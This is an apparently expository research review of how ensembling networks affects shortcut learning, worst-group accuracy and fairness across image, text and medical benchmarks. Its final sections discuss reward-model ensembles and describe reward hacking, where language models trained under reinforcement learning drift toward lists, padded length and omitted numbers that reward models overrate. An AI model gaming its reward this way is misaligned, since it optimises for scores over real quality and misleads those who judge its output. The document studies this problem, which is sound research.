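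Networks learned some of the four cues more easily than others, although all four were equally predictive. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to complexity, since many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple cue than a complex one. Some methods train ensemble members to differ from one another to try to overcome this preference for simple cues, but *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that leading methods for learning more features can fail badly under strong spurious correlations.

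### Average accuracy under shift and worst-group accuracy

Even if the members use different shortcuts, the gain that Lin and colleagues derive is an average over many possible settings. In the worst setting of their main example, all six shortcuts point to "cow" when the animal is a dog. Each network then gives "cow" three points and "dog" two, so the average favors "cow" by the same ratio, and adding more networks of this kind would not help. At $p=0.9$, the probability that all six shortcuts point to the same wrong class is only about 0.15%, so this setting barely affects mean accuracy. Ensembling therefore raises mean accuracy, but accuracy in the worst setting remains zero.

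Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles of conventionally trained networks may still depend heavily on spurious features and fail in the worst case. They use average accuracy because worst-case analysis cannot explain why averaging does so well in practice. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open what happens to worst-group accuracy.

The worst setting is rare in their model because the shortcuts fail independently. The background of a Waterbirds image also contains several cues, such as trees, a horizon or the color of water, but they all come from the same scene. When a waterbird appears in a forest, these cues all point to "landbird". Similarly, when a CelebA photograph shows a blond man, the cues to gender will mostly point the same way. Members that relied on different cues would therefore make the same error on these groups, much as if the data had a single shortcut.

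Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested a case with one dominant shortcut. They used ColoredMNIST, a two-class digit task in which color predicts the label, and reversed that link at test time. A single network had 10.3% accuracy, and an ensemble of 20 had 9.9%. They explain that a change in the relation between features and labels mainly increases the bias that members share, whereas a change in what the inputs look like mainly increases the variance between members, which averaging reduces. On PACS, where the test images are in a style missing from the training data, an ensemble of 20 had 88.0% accuracy and a single network had 85.5%.

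### Evidence from real photographs

Lin and colleagues' evidence from real images comes from WiSE-FT, which uses a different kind of averaging. The method starts with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, fine-tunes a copy of it on ImageNet, and then averages the weights of the original and the copy into a single network. On five variants of ImageNet, including ones with sketches and objects in unusual poses, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy, and 63.0% for the averaged network.

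On all five variants, the averaged network correctly classified a substantial number of images that both of the models it was averaged from misclassified, as in the example of the dog on grass. Maps of the image regions each model relied on suggest that the two models used different features. But the two differ in much more than their seed, since only one was fine-tuned on ImageNet, and averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions. These results therefore do not show that a seed ensemble would correct such images.

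The experiment also confirms that overconfidence can interfere with averaging. On one variant, the fine-tuned model was 37% accurate, although its average confidence was above 70%. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it with two techniques that limit overconfidence, mean accuracy after weight averaging rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so errors can be spread over many wrong answers. These figures are also average accuracies, not accuracies on the worst class.

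## Measured effects on weak classes and minority groups

A network can do badly on a group of images because they are hard to classify, because the training set contains few of them, or because a shortcut points to the wrong label. Most published measurements of how ensembling affects weak groups cover hard or rare images. Fewer cover groups where a shortcut points to the wrong label, and the gains there are smaller or less certain.

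### Hard classes

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, measured how seed ensembles affect accuracy on hard classes. They used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. Every class has the same number of training images, so a class with low accuracy is hard rather than rare. For each of several architectures, they trained 20 networks with the same data and settings and averaged their predictions. They then compared the ensemble with a single network on the single network's ten worst and ten best classes. The table gives six of their twelve results, each showing the single network's accuracy and then the ensemble's.

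| Dataset and architecture | Ten worst classes | All classes | Ten best classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 49.7% → 59.1% | 73.6% → 78.2% | 92.0% → 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4% → 57.3% | 71.2% → 77.0% | 91.5% → 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MLP-Mixer | 33.0% → 40.9% | 60.3% → 66.7% | 84.5% → 88.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.6% → 24.8% | 49.3% → 56.5% | 84.2% → 86.6% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 26.2% → 38.7% | 60.4% → 67.0% | 89.2% → 90.3% |
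| TinyImageNet, ViT | 17.2% → 22.4% | 51.2% → 57.0% | 84.2% → 85.6% |

Across all twelve results, accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points on the ten worst classes and by 1 to 4 points on the ten best. Ko and colleagues mostly report the gains as ratios, which makes the contrast look larger. On TinyImageNet, for example, accuracy rose by up to 55% of its starting value on the worst classes and by at most 5% on the best.

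The ten best classes had little room to improve, but in nine of the twelve cases the ensemble removed a larger share of their errors than of the errors on the ten worst. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it removed 27% of the errors on the best classes and 19% on the worst. On TinyImageNet, the worst classes gained about as many points as the average class, except with VGG16.

The way the classes were chosen may also exaggerate the gain. Some of a network's errors on its ten worst classes are due to chance, so almost any other network would do slightly better on them. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the amount of disagreement between networks suggests that this effect explains at most two or three points of the nine-point gain. However, the appendix lists the worst classes by the ensemble's accuracy, and choosing them that way would understate the gain.

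Having many classes also helps an ensemble, because wrong answers can split between several labels, so the correct label can win without a majority. Accuracy can therefore improve even on classes where a single network is right only 17% of the time. Ensembles don't have this advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have only two labels each.

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes was still rising at 20 and continued to rise, more and more slowly, in ensembles of up to 50. One would expect this if hard classes contain many images on which the networks are almost evenly split, since an ensemble needs many members to settle those. The worst classes also gained more from ensembling when Ko and colleagues corrupted the test images, for example with noise or snow. The largest relative gain was 20% at the mildest level of corruption and 40%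 at the most severe.

### Whether the networks share their errors on hard classes

To explain the gains, Ko and colleagues measured the disagreement between networks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, two networks disagreed on 7.78% of the images in the ten best classes and 39.89% in the ten worst. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 9.22% and 33.21%. Across architectures, disagreement correlated with the gain in accuracy at 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. They conclude that the low accuracy on the worst classes does not come from "a systemic failure" and that ensembling can overcome it.

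Their figures only partly support this. Two networks that disagree on 33% of the images in the worst TinyImageNet classes give the same label to the other 67%. But a single network is right on only about 17% of these images, so the two must agree on the same wrong label for at least about half of them. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives at least 10%. The ensemble of 20 networks still misclassified three quarters of the images in the worst TinyImageNet classes. Some of the failure on hard classes therefore varies between seeds, but on TinyImageNet a large part is shared.

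Ko and colleagues also tested which part of the seed makes the networks differ by varying the initial weights, the order of the training batches and the random changes to the images one at a time. Changing only the batch order made the networks' accuracy during training vary as much as changing all three. With the batch order fixed, the other two had little effect. Ganesh and colleagues found the same for the gap between women and men in income prediction. Accuracy during training is an indirect measure of how much networks differ, because two networks can be equally accurate throughout and still make different errors.

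Ensembles whose members differed only in batch order usually had a smaller accuracy gap between the best and worst classes than ensembles whose members differed in every respect. With ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, varying only the random image changes reduced the gap most. Ko and colleagues note that high learning rates, which they used, make batch order matter more, so the ranking may differ under other settings.

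### Rare groups and difficult groups

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, studied groups that are rare, hard to classify or both. In their first experiment, a small network classified artificial people, represented by points on a plane, as healthy or diseased. They varied the proportions of men and women in the training data and made the task harder for women by flipping some of the women's training labels.

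In one example, 20% of the training data were men, and 40% of the women's labels were flipped. An ensemble of 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3%. Men, for whom accuracy was lower, gained the most, and the gap between the groups shrank from 1.9 points to almost nothing. At every noise level and every mix of men and women, ensembling raised accuracy for both groups and reduced the gap. Results were similar when the women's task was made harder by setting the line between their healthy and diseased points at an angle to the men's, instead of by flipping labels.

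Claucich and colleagues then fine-tuned networks on CelebA, but first gave the four combinations of gender and hair color equal numbers of images, "to avoid known spurious correlations". (They report 4,350 images per group, but CelebA has only about 1,750 blond men, so this figure must include repeated images or count something else.) Half of the men and half of the women in the balanced data are blond, so gender does not help a network predict hair color. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts, even though CelebA is the dataset best known for one.

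On the balanced data, networks were less accurate on men than on women. The gap was smallest when men made up 80% of the training images. With that mix, an ensemble of 20 networks gained 1.5 points on men and 0.7 on women, which narrowed the gap by 0.8 points. Changing the mix from 50% men to 80% had already narrowed it by 3.4 points, so the mix mattered more than ensembling.

They ran the same kind of test on CheXpert, where the task was to detect lung opacities. The best mix was 40% men and 60% women, and women were the less accurate group. Their accuracy rose by 4.4% with 20 networks. The gap was smallest with three networks, and with more networks women overtook men. A gap can grow again while both groups improve, which is one reason to look at each group's accuracy as well.

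Claucich and colleagues point out that they had no direct measure of difficulty. They called a group harder if networks did worse on it after training on balanced data, but networks may do worse on a group because its images vary more, so that the same number of examples covers them less well.

### Groups defined by age, gender and race

Schweighofer and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained networks to predict age, gender or race from face photographs in the FairFace dataset, then tested them on FairFace and a second dataset, UTKFace. For each predicted attribute, they compared groups defined by one of the other two. They also trained networks to recognize chest X-rays with no abnormal finding in the CheXpert dataset. This made 15 tasks, each with two labels and two groups. They mainly compared ensembles of ten ResNet-50 networks with their average member.

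The evaluation focused mainly on gaps between the groups. Equal opportunity difference is the advantaged group's accuracy minus the disadvantaged group's, measured only on examples with the positive label. Average odds difference is the average of the absolute values of this gap and the corresponding gap for the negative label. Statistical parity difference is the difference between the groups in how often the model predicts the positive label, whether or not the prediction is correct.

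Accuracy on the face tasks rose by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The gap on the positive label grew in nine of the 15 tasks, shrank in four and stayed the same in two, though many of these changes were tiny. The largest changes were increases. When the networks predicted age from FairFace photographs, the gap between men and women grew by 1.7 points, from 15.3. When they predicted gender, the gap between younger and older people shrank by 0.7 points, from 11.4. The gap mostly changed where single networks already had a substantial one, and it changed more for larger networks.

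In the age task, ensembling raised accuracy on men with the positive label but did not change accuracy on women with the positive label, which had started 15 points lower. Accuracy on both men and women with the negative label rose, more so for women, so women gained overall. If women with the positive label were the worst of the four groups, worst-group accuracy did not change.

In all 15 tasks, ensembling significantly raised accuracy for both groups compared. Splitting each of these by positive and negative label gives four groups in this report's sense, each sharing a label and an attribute. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the four in any task.

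Few of these tasks contain a known shortcut. Schweighofer and colleagues note that the makers of FairFace balanced it so that the labels are about equally common in each group. CheXpert's labels are not balanced this way, so a network could use signs of a patient's age as evidence about the diagnosis. The gap between CheXpert's age groups on the positive label grew by 0.8 points, from 17.4.

### A measure of diversity for each group

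Schweighofer and colleagues suspected that the group whose predictions vary more between members gains more. They measured this by comparing the log-likelihood of the ensemble with that of its members. With $p_m(x_i)$ as the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct label of image $x_i$, the diversity over a group's $n$ images is

$$\text{DIV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x_i)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(x_i)\right].$$

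Diversity is zero if all ensemble members give the correct label the same probability and positive otherwise. It differed clearly between the groups in the tasks where ensembling changed the gaps between them, and was nearly the same across groups in the other tasks.

High diversity, like any reduction in log loss, does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the diversity is 0.14 and the ensemble is right. If they give it 0.2 and 0.01, the diversity is 0.85, but both members and the ensemble are wrong. Diversity can therefore be high in a group where a shortcut misleads the networks, provided they differ in how confidently they are wrong.

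To test whether diversity causes the unequal gains, Schweighofer and colleagues built artificial groups from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The task was to distinguish T-shirts from shirts, and each input joined two pictures. In the first group the two pictures were identical, and in the second they were different pictures of the same type of garment. The second group offers more evidence, and networks can differ in which picture they use. Accuracy rose from 89.4% for single networks to 92.4% for the ensemble, and nearly all of the gain was in the second group. Its lead over the first group on the positive label grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

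In a second experiment, they controlled how much extra evidence the second group had. Each input in the first group contained one picture and one square of random noise. For the second group, they replaced the noise with a blend of noise and a second picture, where $\alpha$ is the second picture's weight.

| Weight $\alpha$ of the second picture | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Gap on the positive label, one network | Gap, ensemble |
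|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 1.5 points | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.1% | 89.6% | 6.9 points | 10.5 |
| 1 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 7.9 points | 13.3 |

As the second picture became clearer, diversity increased in the second group, and ensembling raised accuracy more and widened the gap more. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that an ensemble gains by combining features that its members learned separately. The weaker group, which had only one picture, gained little because the networks had a single source of evidence and made much the same errors. Both pictures were valid evidence, however, so the experiments did not test what happens when one of them is misleading.

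### Separate thresholds for each group

A two-class network normally predicts the positive label when it gives that label a probability above 0.5. Schweighofer and colleagues set a different threshold for each group to reduce the gaps, an established method that leaves the networks unchanged. They used labelled validation data to find the most accurate pair of thresholds that kept the gap below a chosen limit.

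In the FairFace age task, the limit was the average gap of single networks. The ensemble's gap on the positive label fell from 17.1 to 15.7 points, close to the single networks' 15.3, and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%. For gender prediction with groups defined by age, the target gap was five points. The ensemble's gap fell from 10.7 to 5.4 points and its accuracy stayed at 91.3%. Single networks reached a gap of 4.8 points, but their accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.7%.

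Thresholds work well on ensembles because averaging makes the predictions less extreme. A typical single network gives most images a probability near 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives similar accuracy, and the best one varies from run to run. An ensemble gives intermediate probabilities to the images on which its members disagree, so each group had a clear best threshold that was consistent between runs. Weighting some members more than others did not reliably help.

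The method requires group labels for the validation data and for each person the model classifies in use. The thresholds also transfer imperfectly between datasets. When Schweighofer and colleagues chose them on FairFace and applied them to UTKFace, some gaps stayed well above the limit.

The paper does not test the method on a benchmark like CelebA. There, a model must use one threshold for all men, because hair color is what it is trying to predict. Lowering the threshold for "blond" would probably correct some errors on blond men and cause new ones on men who are not blond. Networks already classify more than 99% of non-blond men correctly, so some of that accuracy could be given up to improve accuracy on blond men.

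*OxEnsemble* (2025) describes a more recent method for small medical datasets that corrects each ensemble member separately. Each member trains on a different part of the data, and the rest is used to adjust that member until it meets a requirement, such as finding at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. The method differs from a plain ensemble because the requirement itself protects the weak group.

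### Why the three studies seem to conflict

Ko and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from ensembling, while Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that ensembling can reduce it. One reason for the difference is that they chose groups differently. Ko's team selected classes for their low accuracy, and networks trained from different seeds often disagree on images that are frequently misclassified. Schweighofer's team defined groups by age, gender and race. Networks can agree more on the less accurate of these groups, in which case the more accurate group gains more from averaging.

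The studies also measured different things. If accuracy rises from 50% to 59% in one group and from 92% to 94% in another, the weaker group has the larger gain both in percentage points and relative to its starting accuracy, but the gain removes a smaller share of its errors. Equal opportunity difference ignores examples with negative labels, so it can grow while overall accuracy rises in both groups.

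The three studies largely agree on the accuracy of each group. In the experiments described so far, ensembling raised accuracy or left it about the same in both weak and strong groups. But the weak groups were weak mostly because they were hard or rare. When networks rely on a shortcut that fails for a group, they may all share more of their errors.

### Blond men in CelebA

Ko and colleagues also trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with the correlation between gender and hair color left in place. Average accuracy rose from 92.02% for one network to 94.04% for the ensemble, and accuracy on the minority group rose from 9.44% to 21.80%. They label this group as blond men in their plot but describe it by the attribute "male" in the text. It cannot consist of all men, because a network that called every man "not blond" would be right about 98% of them.

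The lower figure, 9.44%, comes from one network, not from the average of the 20. The method section describes a single base network as the starting point for all the comparisons. The figure is also consistent with a single network because it equals 17 of the 180 blond men in the test set. The ensemble classified about 39 of them correctly and misclassified the other 141, or 78%.

Accuracy on blond men rose by a factor of 2.3, although a majority vote can at most double its members' mean accuracy. Ko and colleagues averaged predictions instead of counting votes, so the limit does not strictly apply, but even doubling the accuracy would require an improbable arrangement of errors. More likely, the base network was less accurate on blond men than most of the other networks, in which case the ensemble's gain over a typical member was smaller than 12 points.

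Most of the improvement in average accuracy came from groups other than blond men. A two-point increase on a test set of about 20,000 images is a net gain of about 400 correct predictions, and only about 22 of those were for images of blond men.

The ensemble was also far less accurate on blond men than single networks from other studies. Liu and colleagues' network classified 47.2% of blond men correctly. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% for one network after standard training, and 66.5% for a stronger baseline trained without group labels. On Waterbirds the figures are 69.1% and 77.9%. The choice of network and training settings can therefore affect worst-group accuracy much more than the number of networks.

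### A direct test on Waterbirds and CelebA

*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024) includes a plain ensemble as a baseline on three datasets with spurious correlations, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. The networks started from pretrained weights, and the ensemble predicted by majority vote. The results are averages over three runs.

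| Dataset | Average accuracy, one network | Average, ensemble | Worst group, one network | Worst group, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.8% | 84.4% | 54.1% | 59.3% |
| CelebA | 95.5% | 95.6% | 32.3% | 37.2% |
| CivilComments | 90.1% | 90.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% |

On the two image datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by about five points while average accuracy barely changed. The Waterbirds average weights all test images equally, and 11% of them show waterbirds on land. A 5.2-point gain on that group would raise the average by 0.6 points, which is the whole increase. The ensemble therefore seems to have improved accuracy on the worst group while leaving combined accuracy on the other groups unchanged.

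The gain on blond men is notable because the single networks classified fewer than a third of them correctly. To improve on that, the vote must have corrected more errors than it introduced, so the networks did not all fail on the same men. Still, a five-point gain is only about nine of the 180 men, and the ensemble misclassified 113 of them.

Three runs are too few to be sure of these gains. On both image datasets, the gain is three to four times its standard error, which is borderline evidence with so few runs. On CivilComments, the gain could be random variation between runs.

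The table's Waterbirds figures are for ResNet-18 networks, but Kenfack and colleagues list the same ensemble accuracies, 84.4% and 59.3%, for larger ResNet-50 networks. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. A single ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 65.6%, so if the figures belong to the larger networks, the ensemble lowered worst-group accuracy by six points instead of raising it by five. They write that the ensemble improved it, which suggests that the figures belong to the ResNet-18 networks. For CelebA, the two comparisons give different figures, and the ResNet-50 ensemble was barely better than a single network, at 37.7% against 37.5%.

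Changing the data had a much larger effect than ensembling. When Kenfack and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each ResNet-18 on a small set with equal numbers from every group, a single network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 54.1% to 86.7%. An ensemble of the retrained networks reached 90.0%. On CelebA, retraining raised a single network's worst-group accuracy from 32.3% to 88.9%, and the ensemble reached 90.3%.

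Kenfack and colleagues mainly studied whether one small network can replace an ensemble by learning to imitate its averaged predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that such a network keeps part of the gain in average accuracy, but Kenfack and colleagues found that imitation lowered worst-group accuracy. A ResNet-18 that imitated several ResNet-50 networks had a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% on Waterbirds and 28.8% on CelebA, compared with 54.1% and 32.3% for a ResNet-18 trained directly on the labels. Imitation reduced accuracy less when the student network was as large as its teachers, so they attribute the loss mainly to the student's smaller size.

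### Regions, rare species and online comments

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) tested ensembles on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In one task, networks classify land use from satellite images taken in later years than the training images, and are scored on their accuracy in the worst of five world regions. In another, they identify animals in photographs from new camera locations, and the score weights rare and common species equally. Ensembles did clearly better than single networks on both tasks.

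On CivilComments, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks on the worst group. This result is consistent with the small difference Kenfack and colleagues found. At first sight, ensembles helped with difficult regions and rare species but not with groups for which a shortcut leads to wrong predictions.

This comparison is confounded, however, because both image tasks used convolutional networks while CivilComments used a pretrained language model. Ensembles of that language model also failed to improve accuracy for the tenth-percentile reviewer when predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, a task with no particular known shortcut. The type of model or the way it was trained may therefore explain the result better than the shortcut does. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of the language-model ensembles reached nearly the same solution because they started too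 close together, from the same pretrained weights. But their image classifiers also started from shared pretrained weights, and ensembling did improve those results.

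## Ensembles whose members share a pretrained model

Seligmann and colleagues suspected that their language models had started too close together to benefit from ensembling. The same could happen in many ensembles, because networks now often start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. The members of such an ensemble usually start from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so they begin with the same features and can differ only through fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

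In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a network's random initial weights determine which of several features it learns first. When all the members start from the same pretrained checkpoint, that checkpoint largely determines the order for all of them. If it represents forests more strongly than birds' bills, every member starts fine-tuning with that imbalance.

### One checkpoint or five

*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of five image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint with ensembles of five classifiers each fine-tuned from a different, separately pretrained checkpoint. On SUN-397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, using separate checkpoints raised the ensemble's accuracy from 62.2% to 64.7%. The gain was 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes.

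To see how similar two networks were, the study measured the accuracy of networks on the line between them, with weights $(1-\alpha)w_1+\alpha w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two networks. Between networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint, accuracy hardly dropped anywhere along the line, so both lay in the same loss basin. Higher learning rates and longer training could push networks out of the basin, but those networks lost the benefits of pretraining, and their ensemble got worse. A gentler method, which fine-tunes one network and then trains the other members from it, closed about 80% of the gap on SUN-397 and half of it on CIFAR-100, but none on CIFAR-10.

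*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of ensemble on 19 tasks with only 1,000 training examples each. A single network had an average accuracy of 70.6%. Ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed reached 74.9%, most of the way to the 76.5% reached by ensembles of networks with different pretraining seeds. The second kind also varied the learning rate, which may explain part of its lead.

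These are average accuracies, and a shared checkpoint does not necessarily lower accuracy on a minority group. Pretraining on varied photographs makes birds easier to recognize, and it is better for all members to use the bird than for members to differ because some don't. Networks that share a checkpoint can also behave differently, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs did, differing widely on sentences where the shortcut failed.

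### Twenty-five reward models

The most detailed comparison of pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds concerns reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during its training. To train a reward model, people compare two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and the network learns scores $r$ such that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If the scores depend on a spurious feature such as length, it will produce more and more answers with that feature, whether or not they are better. This is called reward hacking. The language model experiments below measure errors that networks share, not worst-group accuracy under a known shortcut. They are relevant because averaging fails for the same reason in both cases.

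Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The pretraining seed determined both a model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw.

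The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. At the XL size, they predicted people's preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for any task and size.

The models often chose different answers when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for selection. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two XL reward models with the same pretraining seed scored the same summary highest 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so 26% of the time. Random choices would match 1.6% of the time. Reward models also tended to overrate the summaries they selected. Selecting the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 according to the model used for selection, by 1.96 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.68 according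 to models with a different one. Models from one checkpoint therefore shared part of the overestimate, and these errors were underspecified, since they differed between equally accurate models.

Before averaging, Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the scores on a common scale. The formula above depends only on the difference between two scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. During training, they added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

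They then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. The table gives the win rate, the share of prompts for which the selected answer beat one from the original language model. The reward model selected from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers, and a larger reward model determined which answer won.

| Task | Size | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
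|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers | Base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers | Large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers | XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model at every size, and varying the pretraining seed always helped more. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the XL comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Single reward models again did significantly worse on both tasks. The advantage of different pretraining seeds remained significant for summaries but not for assistant answers.

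A simple model explains the ranking. Suppose a reward model's error on an answer is $a+u+v$, where $a$ is the same for every model from the pipeline, $u$ depends on the pretraining seed and $v$ on the fine-tuning seed. If $u$ and $v$ are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, the expected squared error of an average of $M$ models is

$$a^2+\sigma_u^2+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{M}\ \text{ (one checkpoint)},\qquad a^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2}{M}\ \text{ (a checkpoint each)}.$$

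If all members start from one checkpoint, averaging cannot reduce the contribution of $\sigma_u^2$ or $a^2$. If each member starts from a separate checkpoint, averaging reduces the contribution of $\sigma_u^2$ but not that of $a^2$.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shared

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, puts much more pressure on a reward model than selecting from 64 answers does. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps the language model close to its original version, so a smaller $\lambda$ allows it to change more. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.01 in the Reddit task, the larger reward model's score for the summaries fell when training used a single large-size reward model or an average over fine-tuning seeds. With an average over pretraining seeds, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. With base-size reward models it fell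 in all three cases, so even the more varied ensemble did not prevent reward hacking.

Some of the resulting habits were easy to see:

- About half of the assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but also makes the summaries less informative.

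The ensembles in these tests varied the pretraining seed, and the same habits appeared when their members were used singly. In the preference data, people slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, so part of the error on summaries is structural, because using length improves predictions on the training data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so they did not predict preference overall. Yet training with three of the five members individually led to lists in about half the answers, as did training with the ensemble. An error can thus be common to most seeds even when the shortcut does not predict the label in the training data.

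On news summaries, ensembles improved little on single reward models, and it hardly mattered which seed varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less. They also point out that training can move answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### What an ensemble with a shared bias converges to

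Much of the later work on reward ensembles aimed to reduce the computing resources they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. These members have even more in common than Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what happens as an ensemble grows. If a language model starts as $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and training finds the best balance between the reward $r$ and the penalty, the result gives answer $y$ a probability

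$$\pi_{r,\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $R_n$ the average of $n$ reward models drawn independently from one distribution (such as different seeds of a pipeline), and $\bar r$ the mean of that distribution. All rewards are bounded. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb E_{\pi(R_n,\lambda)}[r^*]\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E_{\pi(\bar r,\lambda)}[r^*]\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

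and that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The proof has two steps. First, two reward functions that are close to each other lead to language models with similar true rewards. Second, the average of $n$ independent draws is typically within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its mean. If the reward models are right on average, so that $\bar r=r^*$, a large ensemble is as good as the true reward. If they share a bias, the ensemble converges to the language model that the biased mean reward produces.

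For example, suppose a language model gives a concise answer and a padded one equally often, and the true reward is 1 for the concise answer and 0 for the padded one. The reward models overrate the padded answer by 1.5 on average, with some variation between seeds, so their mean reward is 1 for the concise answer and 1.5 for the padded one. At $\lambda=0.25$, 2% of answers would be padded after training on the true reward, compared with 88% after training on a very large ensemble. A stronger penalty, $\lambda=1$, would reduce the 88% to 62% but raise the 2% to 27%.

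The theorem is about limits, and its guarantee for a finite ensemble can be weak. If no reward exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the bound includes a constant that can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, which is about five billion when $B=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles and instead cited the earlier evidence.

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal a bias they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling a good answer from one that every member overrates therefore requires information beyond the scores, such as verified answers.

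### Reward models built on different language models

Using language models from different developers varies pretraining more drastically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) found that the choice of base model changes what a reward model favors, even when the preference data are identical. In one example, two reward models from the same developer scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

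Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 77,000 comparisons. The difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Averaging can balance biases like these because they point in different directions, but it cannot balance a bias that all the families have.

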